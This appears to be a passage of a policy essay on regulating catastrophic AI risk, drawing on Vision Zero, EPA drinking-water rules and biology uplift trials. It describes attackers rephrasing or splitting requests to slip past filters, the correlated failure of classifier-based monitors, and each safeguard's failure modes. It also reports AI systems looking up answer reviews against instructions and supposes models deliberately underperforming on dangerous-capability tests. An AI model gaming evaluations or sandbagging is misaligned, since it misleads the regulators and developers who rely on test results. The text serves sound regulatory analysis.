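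Sweden's roads have become much safer. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, the official casualty statistics, counts 203 road deaths in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War. The preliminary count for 1996 was 525. Deaths have therefore fallen by about 60 percent, or slightly less on a like-for-like basis, because the statistics have systematically excluded suicides since 2010. Preliminary figures in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* put Sweden's 2025 rate at 20 deaths per million inhabitants, among the lowest in the EU.

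It is hard to say how much of this the zero goal caused. Deaths had already fallen 37 percent between 1989 and 1995, before anyone adopted the goal, and Belin and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to an end to traffic growth and fewer young drivers. The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) reports that deaths fell 26 percent from 2012 to 2021, compared with 25 percent in the EU as a whole. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the EU has its own Vision Zero goal of coming close to eliminating road deaths by 2050. Trafikverket credits better infrastructure and safer cars for the long decline in deaths among car occupants. One would expect better roads if designers took responsibility, but carmakers also sell safer cars in countries without a zero goal.

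The Swedish record is therefore weak evidence that a zero goal saves lives, but it is good evidence that a country can keep such a goal for nearly three decades without banning cars.

### Empty promises and lost cures

A politician gives up nothing by adopting a zero goal, so it may be an empty promise. Austin, Texas, has a zero goal for its streets, but the City of Austin's *Severe crashes show downward trend in 2025* gives a preliminary count of 99 deaths for the year, up 2 percent, although serious injuries fell 28 percent. Sweden is also behind schedule. According to Trafikverket's *Analysis of road safety trends 2022*, the country's interim target is to cut yearly deaths from 266, the average for 2017 to 2019, to at most 133 in 2030. Deaths have fallen by about 4 percent a year since then, but getting from 203 to 133 in five years would require a drop of about 8 percent a year.

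But without the target of 133, no one could tell that Sweden is behind. An unreachable goal is worth having only if it comes with interim targets and scheduled reviews, and the objection would be valid against an AI law without them. An AI law couldn't copy Sweden's target, because there is no yearly toll of AI catastrophes to cut in half. Sweden also tracks conditions that affect the number of deaths, such as drunk driving and the use of seat belts and helmets. Targets for AI would probably have to be of that kind, for example the share of misuse attempts that a model's filters stop in independent tests.

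A more serious objection is that a zero goal ignores the lives AI might save. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can distort regulatory priorities and stifle innovation. To use invented figures, suppose a new model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, and the developer could remove a risk of killing a million people by delaying the model's release for a year. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the delay saves 10 expected lives and loses 10,000. The delay saves more lives than it loses only if the risk is above 1 in 100.

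The zero-risk goal doesn't require anyone to wait. Only the feasible limit binds developers, and the agency considers cost when setting it, so it can count a delayed medical treatment as a cost. Water law similarly lets EPA relax a limit where treating the water to meet it would raise the level of another contaminant. An AI statute should probably say that cost includes such delays, since a court might otherwise read "cost" as only the developer's money. Many safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, wouldn't delay medical treatments at all.

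Part of the objection still holds. Vision Zero ranks life above mobility, which is fairly easy to defend. With AI, safeguards that prevent some deaths may also delay cures that would prevent others. A goal that mentions only deaths from catastrophe could expose an agency to criticism for every remaining risk but not for a delayed cure.

### The Benzene decision

American courts have also resisted defining safety as zero risk. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision, the Supreme Court struck down a Labor Department rule that cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The department had issued the rule under the same statute as the cotton-dust standard that the Court upheld a year later. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as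 low as feasible. EPA's reasoning about PFOA was similar.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, answered that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free". Before tightening a limit, the department had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had left a basic policy choice to the department without giving it any guidance.

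The decision doesn't rule out a zero goal. Stevens was interpreting a statute about "safe" workplaces, and Congress can use other words, as it did when it told EPA to aim for no known or anticipated harm. The benzene limit was also a rule that employers had to obey, which a goal is not. The decision matters more for the enforceable half of an AI law, because unless Congress wrote the law clearly, a developer could argue that the agency must show a significant risk before it requires any safeguard. Stevens didn't require scientific certainty and let agencies lean toward overprotection where the evidence was uncertain, but an agency with no evidence about the size of the risk would probably lose.

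His example also leaves out the possibility, important for AI, that one event could kill everyone. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is trivial for one person drinking a glass of water. If there is the same chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8 deaths, but the event would end humanity.

### A number instead of zero

The main alternative to a zero goal is a numeric limit on the tolerable probability of a harm of a given size, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. Other industries use such thresholds. Under U.S. aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

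A risk threshold has several advantages over a goal of zero. It puts biological and cyber risks on one scale, so developers can direct their safety work where it prevents the most harm. If the regulator sets the threshold before the test results come in, a developer has less room to decide afterward that whatever it found was acceptable. A threshold also leaves developers free to find better safeguards. But Koessler and colleagues advise against basing release decisions on risk thresholds alone for now, because risk estimates for AI are so unreliable. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the risk thresholds.

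*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are better at showing whether a harm is possible than how likely it is. Many developers also measure only the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Total risk can then grow even when each release appears to add little. A zero goal has an advantage here because its baseline stays fixed.

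The two approaches disagree less than they seem to. Many industries use two risk thresholds. Above the upper one, the activity may not go ahead. Between the two, operators must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is similar to a best-available-safeguard duty. A zero goal is compatible with an upper threshold, which would serve as a backstop, but not with a lower one, below which the regulator stops asking for improvement.

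### Two models that both miss zero

A goal of zero catastrophic risk can't be used to decide which of two models is worse when both carry some risk. For example, it doesn't rank a model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people against one with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the event | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
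| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 8,000 | 0.1 |
| Average person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 80 billion |

Neither model meets the goal, and telling the agency to get "closer to zero" doesn't settle which is worse. Model A is 100 times closer by probability, but model B is 80,000 times closer by expected deaths. California's definition counts both events as catastrophes, so an agency that only tried to make catastrophes rarer would worry more about model B.

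A defender of the zero goal can answer that the goal isn't meant to rank risks. EPA has the same goal of zero for many contaminants and decides which to tackle first on other grounds. That is a fair answer, but an AI law would then need another basis for setting priorities, and the obvious one is expected deaths.

Existing numeric limits don't help much with the comparison either. Many regulators cap an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues, and model A just meets that limit. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary widely. One British standard for transporting dangerous substances treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, and model B is right at that limit. For the same number of deaths, a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets the limit at 1 in a billion, which model B exceeds by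 a factor of 100,000.

The Dutch nuclear regulator's rule gets stricter as accidents get bigger. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the yearly probability may be at most

> 10⁻⁵ ÷ N²

For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. Nobody wrote the formula with extinction in mind, but for 8 billion deaths N is 800 million and the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. No developer could demonstrate a probability that small, so at this scale the limit is effectively zero.

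### Is extinction just a large number of deaths?

Model A's 8,000 expected deaths a year are fewer than half of the 19,940 deaths on EU roads in 2024 (European Commission, *Road safety statistics 2024*). Most people would still think model A is far worse than European traffic, and they aren't obviously wrong.

Part of the difference is that road deaths occur every year, so officials can count them and find and rebuild dangerous junctions. With model A, almost every year passes without an accident, but if one happens, nobody is left to learn from it. A zero goal that works as a direction relies on later revisions, which would be impossible after extinction.

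The philosopher Derek Parfit gave another reason in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people than the first, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents all future lives. If one counts 100 billion future people among model A's victims, its expected toll rises from 8,000 a year to 108,000. With a trillion, it is about a million. Other philosophers deny that people who never exist have lost anything, and on their view 8,000 may be roughly right. A regulator who ranks risks by expected deaths is taking a side in this dispute, which no measurement will settle.

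One response is to keep the arithmetic but give more weight to worst-case outcomes, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes for cost-benefit analysis of AI rules. The Dutch formula does something similar. Somebody then has to choose the weight. A statute could try to avoid that choice by requiring the agency to address irreversible harms first and rank the rest by expected deaths. Taken literally, though, that would put a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction ahead of a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people, so the statute would need to set a probability below which the agency may ignore a risk.

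## Can AI harm be measured well enough to set a limit?

Researchers can't yet measure catastrophic AI risk well enough to set a limit on it, as EPA does for PFOA. They can measure some of what goes into the risk, and in biology they have come fairly close to measuring how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory. But the best study of this has a wide margin of error, tested models from 2025, and covers only part of one route to a catastrophe.

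### Two calculations for drinking water

The arithmetic for a water contaminant is simple once toxicologists have set a reference dose, an amount a person can take in every day for life without expected harm. If a chemical is harmless below some dose, they calculate the reference dose by taking a dose from a study of people or animals and dividing it by uncertainty factors, which allow for things like unusually sensitive people. EPA multiplies the reference dose by body weight, divides by daily water consumption, and multiplies by the share of people's exposure that comes from water, since they may also get the chemical from food or air.

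As an illustration, take an invented reference dose of 0.005 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, a person who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 2 liters a day, and a 20 percent share for water:

> 0.005 × 70 ÷ 2 × 0.20 = 0.035 milligrams per liter

That would be the health goal, and usually the enforceable limit as well.

A zero goal for a carcinogen needs no calculation, but a calculation can still show how much risk remains at a given limit. Suppose, again as an illustration, that water contains 0.01 milligrams of the chemical per liter, and that each milligram per kilogram per day adds 0.1 to a person's lifetime probability of cancer. Toxicologists call that second figure the slope. For the same 70-kilogram person:

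> 0.01 × 2 ÷ 70 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00003

This is about 3 extra cancers per 100,000 people who drink the water all their lives. Halving the concentration would halve the number, so in a city of a million people, a limit of 0.005 would prevent about 14 more cancers over a lifetime than a limit of 0.01. EPA can weigh that against the cost of the extra water treatment.

Real toxicology is less certain than this. Scientists often estimate the slope from animals or workers exposed to far higher doses than anyone gets from tap water, then assume it holds at low doses. The estimate may be badly wrong. But the regulator at least knows what the substance is, roughly how much people swallow, and what it does at some dose.

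### No unit of exposure

A dose-response graph has exposure along the bottom, and it's hard to say what would go there for an AI model.

One candidate is the amount of computing used in training. Several state laws already use it to decide which models to cover, as does the EU, with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer review.

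The amount of use is also a poor measure of risk. One person asking a chatbot the right questions might add a lot to the risk of a pandemic, while ten million people asking for recipes add nothing. With PFOA, the dose depends on how much of the chemical is in the water and how much water a person drinks, not on the person's intentions.

### Test scores in place of harm

Nobody can measure the harm, so developers and regulators measure what models can do and base capability thresholds on the results. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than the risk itself. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

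A proxy is useful to a regulator only if it rises and falls with the harm. The Virology Capabilities Test illustrates how hard it is to know whether a proxy does this. The test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virus experiment. In early 2025, virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. A year later, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

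Beginners also do much better on such tests with AI than without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available. The models often scored higher on their own, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

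Answering a question about a failed experiment is a different skill from running the experiment, and the test scores alone don't show how much of the first skill carries over to the second. A regulator with only these scores might conclude, without enough evidence, that AI had given beginners the skills of virologists.

Low scores on biology tests are more informative than high scores, which don't by themselves show that a model is dangerous. When models did worse than experts, a developer could reasonably argue that they wouldn't be much help to an attacker. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, points out that models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the tests alone can no longer rule out a danger.

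### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The closest thing to dose-response evidence for AI comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped lab for eight weeks. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Participants received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models.

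The tasks modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 participants who came to nearly every session. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

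After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The estimate is for a single task, so it does not measure the increase in the chance of making a virus.

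The trial was too small to answer its question, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. At the observed success rates, Hong and colleagues had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require about 320 people per group, roughly four times the actual group size.

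Hong and colleagues also found that, within the AI group, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation. A regulator might reply that the advice was often wrong, so heavy use wouldn't be expected to help much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

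Even a much larger trial of this design would not measure most of the steps toward a catastrophe. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. None of them was an expert, and AI might help a trained biologist quite differently.

### From 2025 models to 2026 models

The weak result has two obvious explanations. Beginners may have failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, in which case better chatbots won't help them much, or because the chatbots gave bad advice, in which case better ones will help.

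In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published evidence for the second explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they went through the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Part of the DNA task was to pick the right fragments from a bank of 17 and choose the right method of joining them, which takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right fragments, and 29 of those also used the right method.

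Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so the hands-on part may have been about half the obstacle it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

If a newer model had steered all 60 people to the right fragments and method, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who followed bad advice may also have been less skilled at the bench, and they would still have had to produce the virus. But it shows that the 2025 trial is poor reassurance about 2026 models. It isn't evidence that those models are dangerous, and no comparable trial of them appears to have been published.

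Regular trials would help. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, but it took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. Adding another model to an existing trial costs little. The results would still arrive after the release decision, and METR's proposal relies on the developer being able to tighten the safeguards afterward, which is impossible if it has published the model's weights.

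### Attackers adapt, and models may notice the test

Unlike PFOA in a carbon filter, people who want forbidden information from a chatbot can adapt to its safeguards. They rephrase the question, split it into innocent-looking parts or try another company's model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting biology information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

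A filter's measured performance is hard to interpret. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test, and an attacker makes 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and the developer may close the account, so the 99 percent figure holds only for the attackers in the test. A limit on each model also wouldn't cap what someone can learn by using several models together.

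A model may also change its behavior in response to the test. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes a set of about 9,000 medical questions whose answers come from published expert reviews. The AI systems were supposed to search the web for studies and work out the conclusions themselves. Logs showed that they searched for the reviews containing the answers, against their instructions. Jung connects this to what Anthropic calls evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested.

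Looking up the answers makes a model seem more capable than it is. The opposite error would be worse for a safety regulator, because a model that recognized a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately underperformed would seem safer than it is. Jung's logs aren't evidence that models do this, since they cover medical questions and models that were trying to score well. But they do show that a test result can depend on something other than the ability being tested. Adding more questions wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

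### The hazard is part of the product

A utility can remove PFOA from drinking water, and its customers lose only the cost of treatment. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one people are paying for. A model that can explain why a virus culture died is useful to someone developing a vaccine and, for the same reason, may be useful to someone planning an attack.

This problem affects measurement as well as treatment. A limit of 40 percent on the virology test would have blocked o3 in 2025 and every better model since, for hospitals and vaccine laboratories as much as for criminals. The regulator would be counting the models' useful abilities as harm.

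Chlorine is perhaps the closest parallel in water law to a model's knowledge of virology. Utilities add chlorine to kill germs, and EPA limits how much may remain in the water. EPA can estimate how much illness chlorine prevents and how much harm it does at a given concentration, but neither estimate exists for a model's knowledge of virology.

Developers can partly separate good uses from bad ones by giving verified researchers fuller access and putting filters in front of everyone else. Filters also refuse some legitimate scientific questions, and METR expects this problem to grow as models become more useful to scientists. A regulator would ideally limit the help that reaches people who intend harm, but testing the model alone can't measure that.

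### A record with no catastrophes in it

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may never learn whether they were right, or may learn only once, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, which is one reason well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

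A clean record like this is good news, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 50 percent in each of those years, there would still have been a 6 percent chance of getting through all four without one. So the record is mainly evidence against very high estimates, which nobody holds. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 years without such an attack, and the models and the attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

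Other industries also have to plan for accidents they have never seen, and there are several ways to estimate a risk without a record of catastrophes.

### Multiplying the steps

One method is to list every step that must go right for an attacker, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives a simple example in which an attack has seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, so the whole plan works less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's odds of success stay extremely low even if AI helps with some steps.

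This calculation is a useful reminder that a good test score does not amount to a weapon, but its result depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone who fails at growing cells can usually try again, as the participants in the 2025 trial did. If the attacker gets two independent tries at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing the plan rises from 0.8 percent to 13 percent.

Multiplying can also overstate the combined uplift. If three tasks each had an uplift of 1.42, multiplying would imply that AI nearly triples the chance of completing all three. Hong and colleagues, using a model that allows for differences in skill between participants, estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

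A full estimate of the yearly risk needs more inputs, including the number of people who would try. Suppose an analyst multiplies three inputs to get a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and each input could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 200. If the legal limit were 1 in 10,000, a developer could choose inputs that put its model under the limit, and nobody could prove those inputs wrong. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds.

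Scenario models are better at comparing safeguards than at estimating total risk. If a safeguard halves an attacker's chance of completing one necessary step, it halves the chance that the whole plan succeeds, however uncertain the other steps are. This assumes that the attacker can't switch to a different plan. A regulator could therefore have reasonable grounds for preferring one safeguard to another without knowing the total risk, which would matter for a law that required safeguards instead of setting a measured limit.

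Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established risk methods for frontier AI as still comparatively limited. They cite two efforts from 2025, one led by Wisakanto and one by Campos, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

### Asking experts

When data are missing, regulators can ask experts for probabilities and combine their answers in a structured way. The 2025 trial offered a rare chance to check such estimates, because a companion study had asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to predict the results.

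| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, and four did. They also overestimated how many people without AI would succeed, but by less. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and that several somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

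They were clearly wrong about how hard the work was, but the trial was too small to show whether they were also wrong about how much AI would help. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls just inside the researchers' interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the three core tasks.

An agency can get better estimates from experts by including some questions whose answers it will later learn, then giving more weight to the experts who do well on them. The 2025 trial supplied a few such questions, and regular trials would supply more. But skill at predicting how many undergraduates can grow cells is only loosely related to skill at predicting whether somebody will release a pathogen, so expert estimates for the later steps would remain mostly unchecked.

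### Nuclear accidents that never happened

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown at plants that have never had one. They work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown and take the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators from operating records. According to Koessler and colleagues, U.S. nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. An AI regulator would like to do something similar.

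The main lesson for AI may be that risk estimates can be far too low when they miss a shared cause of failure. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in a million. But if there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance that both fail is about 100 times higher. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators.

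A developer might likewise argue that its model is safe because an attacker has to get past a filter and then a monitoring system, each of which misses 1 attempt in 1,000. If both are built on similar AI models, a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other, and an attacker, unlike a flood, deliberately looks for such weaknesses. Engineers also have decades of records on pumps, whereas a safeguard for a frontier model may be a few months old.

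Nuclear risk assessment methods can still improve AI safety work. They require analysts to write down their assumptions, and they show which parts need to be tested together. I know of no good reason why a regulator couldn't require this today. But the resulting probability estimate would be far less reliable than one for a reactor.

### Counting smaller failures

Incident reports, which California already collects from developers, are a source of real data. An agency would want to count events such as the escapes of AI agents in summer 2026.

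A count of reported failures can show that a risk estimate is too low. If a developer claims that its containment fails less than once in ten years and then reports two failures in one summer, the agency should stop relying on the claim. Reports can also show which safeguards failed and how long the failures went unnoticed, and analysts could use that information in scenario models instead of guesses.

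But developers can report only the failures they detect, so a rise in reports might mean that safeguards are getting worse or that monitoring is getting better. The most skilled attackers are the least likely to be detected, and a developer has little chance of noticing misuse of a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these reports, the agency would also need to know what share of smaller failures leads to one, and it has no past catastrophes from which to estimate that share.

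## Could the law require safeguards instead of a measured limit?

A law can require safeguards without measuring the harm they prevent. The EPA has done this for microbes in drinking water since 1989. The U.S. Congress lets it require treatment techniques for contaminants that suppliers can't feasibly measure, and catastrophic AI risk would easily meet that condition. The microbe rules are still hard to copy for AI, because the EPA knows roughly how well each water treatment works, and nobody knows this yet for most AI safeguards.

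### A goal of zero and no limit at the tap

EPA's 1989 rule covers water from rivers, lakes and similar sources. According to *Surface Water Treatment Rules* (2020), an EPA guide for water suppliers, the rule set a health goal of zero for viruses, the diarrhea-causing parasite Giardia lamblia, and Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease.

A tap water supplier must run treatment that reliably removes or kills at least 99.9 percent of Giardia and 99.99 percent of viruses, according to eCFR's *Subpart H—Filtration and Disinfection*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations. It does not have to show how many viruses are in the water.

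Engineers count these removals in "logs". Each log is a factor of ten, so one log lets 10 percent of the microbes through, two logs 1 percent, and three logs 0.1 percent. Logs are convenient because they add up. If a filter takes out 99 percent of a microbe and a disinfectant kills 90 percent of what is left, the fraction that survives both is

> 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is two logs plus one log, or three in total. The regulations give each treatment step a credit in logs, and a supplier has to collect enough credits to reach the required total.

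The credit for a disinfectant depends on its concentration multiplied by how long it stays in contact with the water. eCFR's *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements* covers Cryptosporidium, a parasite that EPA began to regulate later. One milligram of ozone per liter earns one log against it after about 10 minutes in water at 10°C, or about 4 minutes at 20°C. The credit also depends on the microbe. Earning three logs against viruses takes about 12 times the dose of ultraviolet light needed to earn three logs against Cryptosporidium.

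Suppliers then have to show that the equipment is running properly. Those that don't filter their water must have backup disinfection equipment, or a device that shuts off the water when the disinfectant runs low. An AI rule could similarly require that a model stop answering whenever its misuse filters go down.

### Milwaukee, 1993

In the spring of 1993, Cryptosporidium got through the filters of one of Milwaukee's two water treatment plants. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie et al., 1994) estimated from a telephone survey that 403,000 people had diarrhea as a result. More than 100 people with weakened immune systems died. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer et al., 2003) put the cost at $96.2 million, about two-thirds of it in lost productivity.

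The plant was probably within the federal standards then in force. The 1989 rule's requirements for suppliers that filter their water took effect only on 29 June 1993, after the city had shut the plant down on 9 April. Until then, an older rule limited turbidity (cloudiness) mainly by capping the monthly average at 1 unit. CDC gives the peak in Milwaukee as 1.7 units, and a plant can reach that peak and still average less than 1 over the month. The peak was also below the new rule's limit of 5 units for any single reading. The plant might have failed the new rule's other test, which required 95 percent of the month's readings to be no more than 0.5 units.

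Mac Kenzie and colleagues concluded that the standards "were not adequate to detect this outbreak". The plant's own monitoring was also poor. Create, an engineering magazine, quotes a finding that the monitors for continuously measuring the turbidity of filtered water weren't operating. Milwaukee Water Works describes its monitoring at the time as "rudimentary by current standards".

Even full compliance with the 1989 rule might not have prevented the outbreak, because the rule didn't specifically control Cryptosporidium. Chlorine is not a reliable defense against this parasite, so a plant that filtered and chlorinated its water was effectively relying on filtration alone.

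Turbidity was also a poor indicator of the danger. When filtration failed in Washington, D.C., turbidity reached 9 units, more than five times the Milwaukee peak, yet officials detected no increase in illness. CDC thinks the incoming water probably contained few or none of the parasites.

A list of AI safeguards could have the same blind spot. A developer might earn every credit for preventing biological misuse and still have no barrier against a hazard that the list's drafters hadn't considered. Checking users' identities, for example, doesn't stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own.

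Because of the danger of Cryptosporidium, Congress took the unusual step of barring EPA from relaxing its rules for the parasite on cost-benefit grounds. Lawmakers could do the same for the worst AI hazards while letting regulators weigh costs against benefits more freely for the rest.

### More treatment for dirtier water

EPA set a zero goal for Cryptosporidium in 1998, together with a requirement that large suppliers that filter remove 99 percent of it, according to EPA's *Surface Water Treatment Rules*, a web summary of the whole series of rules. In 2006 it added a requirement that depends on how contaminated the source water is. Suppliers sample the river or lake, typically at least 24 times, and the average puts each plant into one of four classes. eCFR's *Bin classification for filtered systems* sets out how much extra treatment a plant with conventional filtration must provide:

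| Cryptosporidium per liter of source water | Extra removal required |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.075 | None |
| 0.075 to less than 1 | 90 percent (1 log) |
| 1 to less than 3 | 99 percent (2 logs) |
| 3 or more | About 99.7 percent (2.5 logs) |

EPA relies on measurements of source water because it contains enough parasites to count. A plant in the top class should remove all but about 1 in 316,000 parasites (5.5 logs), including those removed by ordinary filtration. If its source water has 3 parasites per liter, the treated water will have about one per 105,000 liters, far too few to find by sampling the tap. So the regulator measures the hazard before treatment, credits each treatment with a certain amount of removal, and calculates what is left.

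An AI regulator could try the same approach. Developers can test a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards switched off, which is like sampling the river. The law could then require stronger safeguards each time a model crosses a capability threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons.

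Some details of the water rule are worth copying. Suppliers can earn half a log of credit for a state-approved program to keep pollution out of the source, but plants in the top two classes must earn at least one log from a short list of treatments that includes ozone, ultraviolet light and membranes. Similarly, a developer with a very capable model shouldn't be able to make up most of its total from staff training and written policies. Suppliers must also do a second round of sampling, and the state must act if the surrounding land changes in a way that could add contamination. The AI equivalent would be to retest a released model when somebody finds a way to make it more capable.

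But the AI version would have no unit like parasites per liter. If a river has ten times as many parasites, one more log of treatment keeps the number in the tap water the same. If a model scores 60 percent on a virology test instead of 40 percent, nobody can say how many more dangerous requests its safeguards need to stop. The top class in the water rule also has no upper limit, so a plant whose source water has 300 parasites per liter needs no more treatment than one with 3. Few rivers get that dirty, but an AI law would need to add classes as capabilities grow.

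### Five safeguards against one hazard

If an agency wanted to write a treatment technique for one AI hazard, help with making biological weapons, it could choose from at least five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The developer removes dangerous biology from the text that the model learns from | The model finds the missing information elsewhere |
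| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | The user disguises the request |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate AI models screen requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | The disguise fools the classifiers too |
| Account checks | The developer verifies who users are before it gives them fuller access | The user has a stolen account |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns and close accounts | The user finishes before anyone notices |

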